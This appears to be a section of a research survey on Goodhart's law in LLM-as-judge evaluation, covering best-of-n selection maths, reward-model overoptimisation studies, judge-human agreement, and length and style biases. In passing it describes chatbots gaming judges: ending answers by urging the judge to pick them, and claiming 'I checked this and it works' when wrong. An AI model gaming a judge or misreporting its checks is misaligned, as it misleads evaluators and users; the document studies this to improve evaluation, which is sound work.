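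Regressional Goodhart occurs because high scores are partly luck. The best-scoring of 20 versions is probably better than most of the others, but it probably also got some lucky verdicts, so its win rate on new prompts will tend to be lower. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest of the same four forms to overcome. Both can be right, because someone who knows how noisy the score is can predict the shortfall and allow for it, but can't eliminate it.

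Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes answers into a range where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the data that a scoring model learned from, it may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a chatbot trained on its scores will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the scoring model learned too simple a rule from a narrow range of examples from cases where the true relationship changes beyond a certain point. Both are hard to anticipate because the evidence lies outside the data.

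Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Answers with more useful information may have more headings because there is more to organise, and a judge may come to favour headings as a result. If a developer then trains a model to put headings on everything, its score rises but its answers contain no more useful information. This can happen even when the answers are ordinary.

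Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. The operator of a leaderboard wants to find the most useful chatbot, while a developer wants its own chatbot to rank first. A developer who knows which judge the operator uses could train the chatbot on that judge's verdicts, or teach it to end each answer by urging the judge to choose it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding cobras. Adding headings to answers is causal Goodhart if the developer mistakes the higher score for a better chatbot, and adversarial Goodhart if the developer does it to mislead the operator.

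Random error in a judge's scores isn't Goodhart's law in itself, and it mostly cancelled out in Yorke's repeated runs of GPT-4.1. It becomes a problem when someone picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the winner's errors are then mostly in its favour. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and it can occur even when the judge is unbiased.

If a judge gives every answer one mark too many, the models' order and win rates stay the same. A constant bias like this misleads only readers who take the mark itself as a measure of quality. An error that depends on a feature developers can change is much more dangerous. Wahi's judge, for example, was too generous to tidy-looking code. It praised one program as idiomatic and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because the program never released the memory it used. As Wahi points out, this kind of leniency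 has a consistent direction, and an optimiser can exploit that.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a model writes n answers to a prompt and a developer keeps the one with the highest judged score, a procedure called best-of-n selection. Measure the score S and the quality Q in standard deviations from their averages for that prompt, and assume that they are jointly normal with correlation r. (Jointly normal means that both follow bell curves and that a straight line describes the relationship between them.) Quality then splits into a part that follows the score and a part that has nothing to do with it:

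Q = rS + √(1 − r²) × E

Here E is a normal variable that is independent of S. Choosing by score has no effect on E, which still averages zero, so

expected quality of the chosen answer = r × m<sub>n</sub>

where m<sub>n</sub> is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for n = 4 and 2.51 for n = 100.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a correlation of 0.27 between GPT-5's scores and reference scores for answers to the same prompt, which might be a realistic value for r. With that value, choosing the best of four answers raises quality by 0.28 standard deviations and the judged score by 1.03. Choosing the best of 100 raises quality by 0.68 and the judged score by 2.51. A developer who took the score at face value would expect almost four times the actual improvement.

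The judge's individual choices are also unreliable. The answer it chooses is worse than the model's average answer about 39 per cent of the time with four candidates, and about 24 per cent with 100. It would need between 5,000 and 10,000 candidates to match a perfect judge choosing from four.

In raw marks the shortfall looks even worse. Gao and colleagues give the formula for a score that equals quality plus independent normal noise. For each extra mark of score, expected quality rises by

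Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

This fraction equals r², or about 0.07 when r is 0.27. An answer that scores ten marks above average is then likely to be about 0.7 marks better than average. The fraction is smaller than r because noise makes the scores vary much more than the quality does.

The figure of 0.27 applies to choosing between answers to one prompt. Landesberg accepts that a judge that does this poorly can still be adequate for comparing whole models. Averaging over several hundred prompts cancels much of the random error, so r should be higher when a developer chooses between versions of a model. But averaging doesn't cancel a bias toward long answers or headings, because the bias shifts scores in the same direction on every prompt.

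### Why quality can fall

In this model, the expected quality of an answer with score s is r × s. As long as r is positive, choosing answers with higher scores always raises expected quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Among the top 1 per cent of answers by score, the correlation between score and quality drops from 0.27 to about 0.09. The score then barely separates better answers from worse ones, but choosing the highest-scoring answer still does no harm on average.

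Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. They show that it can occur even when the judge's errors depend on quality. If quality and the errors are jointly normal and quality varies more than the errors do, quality keeps rising however hard one selects for high scores.

Quality can rise and then fall only if the straight-line relationship no longer holds. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the judge and scores higher than any ordinary answer, and that these answers are one standard deviation worse than average. Everything else stays as before, with r = 0.27.

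| Answers to choose from | Rise in score without the flaw | Change in quality without the flaw | Change in quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.88 | −0.31 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.04 | −1.00 |

A developer who tested this judge with four or 16 candidates would hardly notice the flaw. With 1,000 candidates, a flawed answer turns up and wins 63 per cent of the time, and the chosen answer is on average worse than one picked at random. Capping the scores wouldn't solve this, because best-of-n selection picks the top-ranked answer no matter how large its lead is.

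Errors like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality, selecting for very high scores mostly selects for errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when heavy-tailed errors are independent of quality, extreme selection returns quality to its level before selection. Quality can fall below that level if the largest errors tend to occur on bad answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which it falls towards its minimum.

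El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They also estimate how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Even with a correlation of 0.9, their rule of thumb is to keep at least about half of the candidates. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on the assumed distribution, but they show that an ordinary correlation is a poor guide to what happens at the extremes.

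### Catching up through style

The selection model has no feature that a developer could deliberately change. To add one, suppose that

score = quality + b × style

where style stands for anything the judge rewards beyond its value to the reader, and b is the size of the reward. Let b be 0.5. A strong model has quality 8 and style 2, so it scores 9. A weak model has quality 6 and the same style, so it scores 7. If its developer raises style from 2 to 6, the weak model also scores 9, though it is still two units behind on quality. Treating the scores as Bradley-Terry strengths, its win rate against the strong model goes from 12 per cent to 50.

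Closing a judged gap of D through style alone takes D/b units of style. Halving b, the marks the judge gives per unit of style, only doubles the style a developer must add, which may not matter if style takes little effort. If a unit of quality takes effort c<sub>q</sub> and a unit of style takes c<sub>s</sub>, an extra mark takes c<sub>q</sub> through quality and c<sub>s</sub>/b through style, so style is easier whenever c<sub>s</sub> is less than b × c<sub>q</sub>. With b at 0.5, a developer who only cares about the score should work on style unless it takes at least half as much effort as quality. Testing on more prompts won't help expose this, because the extra marks for style appear on all of them.

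The weak model in this example needed more style than the strong one. An imitation model that merely copied the strong model's style would still trail by the full two marks. So copied style can't fully explain why the crowd workers in the Berkeley study rated so many of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. They must also have missed much of the difference in quality. The formula can include this by giving quality a weight of its own:

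score = a × quality + b × style

If the rater notices only a fifth of the difference in quality, *a* is 0.2. Two models with the same style and a quality gap of two units are then 0.4 marks apart, and the weaker one wins 40 per cent of the time. A rater who can't check facts has a low *a*, so the judged gap is small even if no one has tried to exploit the rater's liking for style.

The weak model can catch up this way only to a point, because too much style makes answers absurd, and the strong model's developer can restore the two-mark gap by making the same changes. The formula holds quality constant, but in practice adding style may lower it, for instance if both compete for space in the answer or for the same training budget. Suppose that *a* is 1 again and each unit of style lowers quality by 0.1. The weak model now needs five more units of style to reach a score of 9, and its quality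 drops to 5.5. The gap in scores has closed, but the gap in quality has widened from 2 to 2.5.

### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this kind of decline in 2022, before chatbot developers widely used judges. They studied reward models, which are language models adapted to output a single number that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train chatbots to raise that number.

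Measuring true quality throughout the optimisation would have required a huge number of human ratings, so the researchers replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined quality as its score. The gold model compared pairs of answers from another language model. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised answers against each proxy, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold score.

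The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point. They used d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 0.6 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. The gold score R then followed these formulas:

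best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose that formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

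The term αd closely matches the selection model above, because the expected highest of n normal draws grows roughly in proportion to d. The selection model has no equivalent of the term −βd². Gao and colleagues noted that regressional Goodhart with normal errors could never make the gold score fall. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

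Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Optimising a larger language model against the same proxy raised the gold score less, and the score peaked at about the same distance. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping the training early.

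Later research has confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds it in methods that train a chatbot directly on preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well when quality was measured by win rates judged by GPT-4, and correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, saw a similar rise and fall in creative writing when language-model judges supplied the training signal. Their more accurate judges often trained worse models, which is evidence against Gao and colleagues' tentative idea that a reward model's error on fixed test data determines how well it withstands optimisation.

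Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found one. The highest gold score that optimisation could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the greatest possible gain by only about 40 per cent. They liken optimisation to choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback, which is close to the selection model above.

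Fresh data during training also helps, though each extra round adds less. By Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the optimisation into k rounds and training a new reward model for each adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

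The cause of the decline is less certain. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails, which would rule out a decline if the errors were independent of quality. They therefore suspect that the errors aren't independent, and that answers that fool a reward model tend to be bad. But they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

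None of these optimisation experiments measured quality by asking people. Gao and colleagues warned that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, as when a rater picks an answer that only appears to do what they asked. The three follow-up experiments have the same limitation, because each used a different model in place of human raters: GPT-4, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and a 32-billion-parameter judge.

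## What agreement with human raters shows

In the best-known comparison between a judge and human raters, the MT-Bench paper found that GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85 per cent of votes in which neither side called a tie, while two experts agreed with each other on 81 per cent. This is still the simplest good argument for using judges. If a second expert wouldn't agree with the first any more often than GPT-4 does, it is hard to see why hiring one would be worth the extra time and money.

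### How the 2023 study measured agreement

Six chatbots, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, answered the 80 MT-Bench questions. The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. Each rater compared answers to at least 20 questions without seeing the chatbots' names, following instructions much like those in GPT-4's prompt. For some maths and reasoning questions, they could also see a reference solution. They cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

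Agreement here means the probability that two raters, picked at random, give the same verdict on a question picked at random. These are the figures for the first question in each conversation:

| | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert | 85% | 66% |
| Two experts | 81% | 63% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4's small lead over the experts doesn't mean much, because it disappears on the follow-up questions when ties are included. There, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 66 per cent of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 67 per cent of the time.

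Agreement falls when ties count because people and model judges rarely agree on which answers are tied. The 85 per cent figure covers 859 of 1,343 comparisons between a GPT-4 verdict and an expert's vote. In these, both had a clear preference, so they were presumably the easier cases. In the other 484, at least one side called a tie, and the percentages imply that both did in only about a third of them.

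Leaving out ties can also hide position bias. Claude-v1 had a much stronger position bias than GPT-4, yet it matched Chatbot Arena's voters on 84 per cent of untied votes, close to GPT-4's 87 per cent. Its inconsistent verdicts had been counted as ties and excluded, leaving 48 per cent of the votes, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4. With ties included, Claude-v1 matched the voters 53 per cent of the time and GPT-4 64 per cent.

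Zheng and colleagues point out that the comparison with human agreement is also slightly unfair to the humans. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The researchers therefore also compared the experts and GPT-4 with the majority vote. Without ties, an expert matched the majority 90 per cent of the time and GPT-4 85 per cent, although the expert had the advantage that their own vote helped determine the majority.

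When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 per cent. The explanations may have covered things the experts had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

### Evidence from newer judges

Some studies from 2026 also find that judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

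κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked the judges that scored a science benchmark. Individual experts agreed with the judges at a kappa of 0.66 to 0.88, and with one another at 0.62 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a judge's scores tracked the average of 16 experts better than the experts tracked one another. This comparison favors the judge, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings. If the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.4 with one another, a seventeenth expert just like them would have a correlation of about 0.6 with the average of the 16, so a judge should have to beat 0.6 rather than 0.4.

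### Easy comparisons raise the average

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 70 per cent of the time when two chatbots had similar win rates, and nearly 100 per cent of the time when one was far better. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of close and lopsided pairs. If agreement were 72 per cent on close pairs and 98 per cent on lopsided ones, and a test had equal numbers of each, overall agreement would be 85 per cent. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model has only close pairs, so the relevant figure is the 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

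Landesberg found a similar problem with best-of-n selection. GPT-5 marked four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. All the answers came from Llama models with normal, helpful instructions. Over all the answers, GPT-5's marks correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which a team might well consider good enough. But choosing the answer with the highest mark achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the answer with the best reference score would achieve. GPT-5 found the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice.

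To explain the gap, Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and others get good ones. Differences between prompts made up 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores and 74 per cent in GPT-5's marks. A judge can get a decent overall correlation by recognising which prompts tend to get poor answers, but this does not help it choose between answers to the same prompt. That choice depends on the correlation between the deviations, which is the 0.27 from the earlier selection model.

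These numbers are enough to work out how little the within-prompt part matters to the overall correlation:

r<sub>overall</sub> = r<sub>between</sub> × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r<sub>within</sub> × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The last term is 0.27 × 0.22, or 0.06. A judge that scored prompts as well as GPT-5 but chose between answers at random would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

The selection model would predict 27 per cent of the possible gain, but the observed figure was 21 per cent. Ties probably explain much of the shortfall, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different marks and gave two answers to the same prompt identical marks two-thirds of the time.

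Having the judge compare two answers directly removes most of these ties. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs this way, the share of ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent. The gain from using the judge to choose between two answers rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent of the possible maximum. Both figures would be lower on close pairs alone, because the 7,000 included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer.

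The improvement didn't carry over to choosing the best of four. In a trial with 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2 per cent of the possible gain with single marks and 12.3 per cent when it compared every pair. In another trial with 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 79.8 per cent with single marks and 68.6 per cent with pairs. Comparing every pair also used more than twice as much text. The trials are small, but they are a good reason to test a judge on the exact decision it will make.

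Answers that are easy to judge inflate these results, as they do on MT-Bench. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose from 21 to 67 per cent, although the judge was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier data release, and they probably aren't human votes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) seems to use the same data, and its reference scores came from GPT-5. The main result doesn't depend on these scores, though. On 512 maths problems, where each answer was either right or wrong, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and the gain was 30 per cent of the maximum.

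Weak agreement on single answers matters less when comparing whole models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and language-model judges rated 300 samples of models' behaviour for traits such as deference and guardedness. On single samples, the correlation between people and judges ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. Averaging the ratings for each model raised the correlation substantially.

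### Which humans?

A judge can agree with one group of people much more than with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowd workers had rated. The scores from a 32-billion-parameter judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'.

The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the second figure doesn't reflect a flaw in the judge. Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers weren't guessing. But their ratings depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which system had written the summary, which made them useless for comparing systems. The cause isn't clear, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first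 scores in the second, while the crowd workers rated once and alone. This is only one dataset, but reports of a judge's agreement with humans should specify who the raters were.

Human raters may also share the judge's mistakes, as the crowd workers in the Berkeley imitation study did. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that a predictor using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4 per cent of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore match about two-thirds of the votes without understanding either answer. This doesn't prove that the experts voted on form, because a better chatbot may also write longer and tidier answers.

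Adding more judges doesn't help if they all make the same kind of mistake. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether chatbots respond with appropriate uncertainty when a medical question leaves out something important. On 50 responses, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 was too lenient in 16 cases and too strict in one. Checking whether the four judges agreed with one another wouldn't have revealed this shared leniency.

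### Consistency, agreement and validity

Take the earlier question about an £80 jacket, where the short answer (£100) is right and the long, friendly one (£96) is wrong.

A judge is consistent if its verdict stays the same when someone asks again or swaps the order of the answers. A judge that always chose whichever answer came first alphabetically would be perfectly consistent, but it would match human raters only by chance.

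Agreement means that the judge's verdicts match those of human raters. If the raters don't check the arithmetic and prefer the friendly but incorrect answer of £96, a judge that also picks it agrees with them perfectly.

A judge is valid if its verdicts track the target quality, in this case whether the price is right. Suppose a judge favours answers that end by checking the result, as in "£100 less 20 per cent is £80". This could work well with ordinary chatbots, because a chatbot that really does the check will usually detect a wrong price. The judge would then be valid for those answers, even if it never did the sum itself.

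Validity under optimisation pressure means that a judge's verdicts still track quality after developers have used them to select or train models. A judge that favours answers claiming to have been checked would lack this validity, because a chatbot trained on its verdicts could learn to end every answer with a confident "I checked this and it works", even when the answer is wrong.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language models and three human annotators rated how comprehensive legal analyses were. The models agreed with one another much more than the annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance), but each model's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the annotators' average. The models may have shared a standard that the people didn't. However, the annotators agreed so little that their average was noisy, and even an ideal judge would probably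 have reached a correlation of only about 0.5 with it.

Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to test whether judges can be consistent without being valid. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made the claim go further than the evidence, for example by saying that a method helps in all river basins when the original said it may help in one. Human annotators decided which edits mattered. Seven judges kept the same verdict after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that mattered. They were particularly bad at noticing when a claim had become more certain without covering any new cases. The test covers only overstated claims, so judges may notice other kinds of error more often.

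### An audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the largest audit so far in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. They used three sets of answers: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with expert votes, 350 items from JudgeBench with labels for objective correctness, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with one preferred answer. They also repeated many judgments and swapped the order of the answers.

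The table shows five of the judges. Repeatability is 1 if a judge always gives the same verdict on the same input. Position bias is the distance from an even split between the first and second positions, so 0.192 means the judge chose one position about 69 per cent of the time. The last two columns leave out ties.

| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias | Match with MT-Bench experts | Match with JudgeBench's correct answers |
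|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 82.8% | 86.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 81.0% | 64.5% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit and also had the strongest position bias. A judge that often picks the answer in the same position can easily repeat its verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 was much less repeatable but far better at identifying correct answers.

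The last two columns are the clearest evidence that a judge's agreement with people doesn't establish its validity. Llama 3.3 70B matched the MT-Bench experts almost as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but was 30 points worse at recognising correct answers on JudgeBench. Anyone choosing between them by agreement alone would have thought them nearly interchangeable. The two tests use different questions, so difficulty may account for some of Llama's drop, but the best judges did better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues mostly switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so some judges may do better in normal use.

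Norman and colleagues also emphasise that, on MT-Bench, every judge's percentage agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.51. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, but ties must explain part of it, because the percentages leave ties out and kappa apparently includes them. On the 2023 figures, including ties lowers kappa from 0.70 (85 per cent agreement, with 50 per cent expected by chance) to 0.49 (66 per cent agreement, with 33 per cent expected by chance).

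That 0.49 is roughly what the best judges of 2026 achieved on MT-Bench, and two experts in 2023 reached only about 0.45 by the same calculation. Disagreement among the experts probably limits how well any judge can do, so MT-Bench's votes are a poor way to tell strong judges apart. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 across the 21 judges on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

### Replacing one judge with another

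In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether upgrading to a newer judge improves measurements. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges. They compared these with four sets of human judgments, including 419 deliberately tricky pairs from LLMBar and 1,997 votes from Chatbot Arena.

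Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a difference that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Both were between Qwen3's smallest model and the next size up. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3 per cent with the smallest model to 61.7 per cent with the larger one. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference.

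The results also depended heavily on the choice of test. On LLMBar, the largest Qwen3 model was 21 points more accurate than the smallest, but on PandaLM, a broader set of pairs, it was a point less accurate. No judge, including two from other companies, came first on all four sets. The best judge had a lower kappa than people on PandaLM (0.75 against 0.92) but a higher one on a set of technical questions (0.62 against 0.56).

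Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped. Five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Majority voting helps when the errors differ from vote to vote, but this judge mostly repeated the same ones. Panels of different judges also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

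### Agreement before anyone optimises for the judge

MT-Bench was new when Zheng and colleagues measured agreement on it, so developers had not yet been able to tune their models to its judge. The two 2026 audits also used existing sets of answers, and Landesberg's study covers a single round of selection with a fixed judge. High agreement in any of these studies shows how well the judge did on the answers tested, and may not hold once a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts.

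A judge's errors can change even when a model has not been trained to please the judge. Landesberg and Narayan used a sample of reference scores to correct a judge's marks for one model, and the correction also worked for three similar models. For a model instructed to be unhelpful, however, the corrected marks overstated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

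## Length, formatting and tone counted as quality

A judge has verbosity bias if it rates longer answers above shorter ones when they are no better. It has style bias if headings, bold text or a particular tone change its ratings when the content stays the same. A weak chatbot can catch up with a strong one by changing its style only if the judge has biases like these.

Longer answers are often better because they cover more of the question, so a judge that usually picks the longer answer may be right. To detect a bias toward length, researchers have to make an answer longer without making it better.

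### Padding and completeness

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether language model judges prefer longer answers that add no information. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding anything new, and put the reworded list before the original, so that each point appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3 per cent), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7 per cent). The judges always called a tie between two identical answers, so the repetition must have swayed them.

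*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested for length bias with two kinds of answer pair, so that a judge couldn't pass simply by disliking long answers. In 50 expansion pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added only elaboration. In 25 truncation pairs, the shorter answer was the longer one cut to about 40 per cent of its length, so the longer one was more complete. A judge that values completeness should prefer the longer answer only in the truncation pairs.

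All five judges chose the full answer in 88 to 100 per cent of the truncation pairs, but they differed on padding. The table's second column gives the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The third column gives the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length on MT-Bench, taken from Norman and colleagues' audit of 21 judges, which included these five. The last column covers formatting.

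| Judge | Preference for padding | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 | +0.68 |

Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers. The evidence is thin, because with no ties a score of −0.12 would mean 28 verdicts for the shorter answer and 22 for the longer one. The preference might not be a fault, since an answer that says the same thing at a third of the length is arguably better.

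The second and third columns seem to contradict each other. Llama 3.3 70B favored padding the most in Soumik's test but showed almost no verbosity bias in the audit, where all 21 judges had correlations below 0.011. The audit used ordinary answers, which differ in much more than length, so a preference for padding may not show up in the overall correlation. An unbiased judge wouldn't necessarily produce a correlation of zero either. If the longer answers on MT-Bench tend to be better, a good judge should prefer them. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one judging prompt and one measure, and they don't claim that verbosity bias has gone away.

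The newest judges may be biased against longer answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used questions from maths and science tests, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They padded one answer and told the judges to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, while five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized it.

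This result depended on testing padding on both answers. If only the worse answer is padded, a judge that penalises padding will look accurate. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer instead, all five of the 2026 judges changed more than 5 per cent of their verdicts, beyond the changes that came from asking again. Some of those changes may have been justified, since the better answer's only advantage was clarity, which padding could have reduced.

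Other measurements from 2026 still find a preference for length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests judges against human annotators in several languages. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than the annotators did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while two small models favoured them by about 2 points less. When the annotators called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7 per cent of the time. In medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher for single questions and up to 3 places higher in longer conversations. That comparison controls for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer, but not for useful information in the extra text.

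### Formatting and tone

Chatbots format their answers with markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. Soumik gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown (last column of the table). To check whether markdown made the answers easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 to 97 per cent for the four judges and 53 per cent for GPT-4o. Two people are too few to show how much readers in general like markdown, but the gap between them and most of the judges is large.

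Soumik also compared nine judging strategies, including a plain prompt, presenting the answers in both orders, taking a majority vote, and giving the judge a marking scheme. Making the judge reason step by step reduced style bias most consistently, but it only lowered Claude's style bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No strategy reduced verbosity bias in every judge.

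Better agreement with people didn't always mean less style bias. Combining step-by-step reasoning, a marking scheme and judging each pair in both orders raised Claude's agreement with MT-Bench's human votes from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent, but its style bias also rose slightly, to 0.73. The same combination lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar's deliberately tricky pairs from 66.5 to 53.5 per cent, probably in part because a verdict that changes with the order becomes a tie, which counts as wrong when one answer is clearly better.

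In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge gave separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, as well as an overall verdict. Across the chatbots they compared, style had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall result, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decided the outcome, because a judge's overall preference could also influence its verdict on style.

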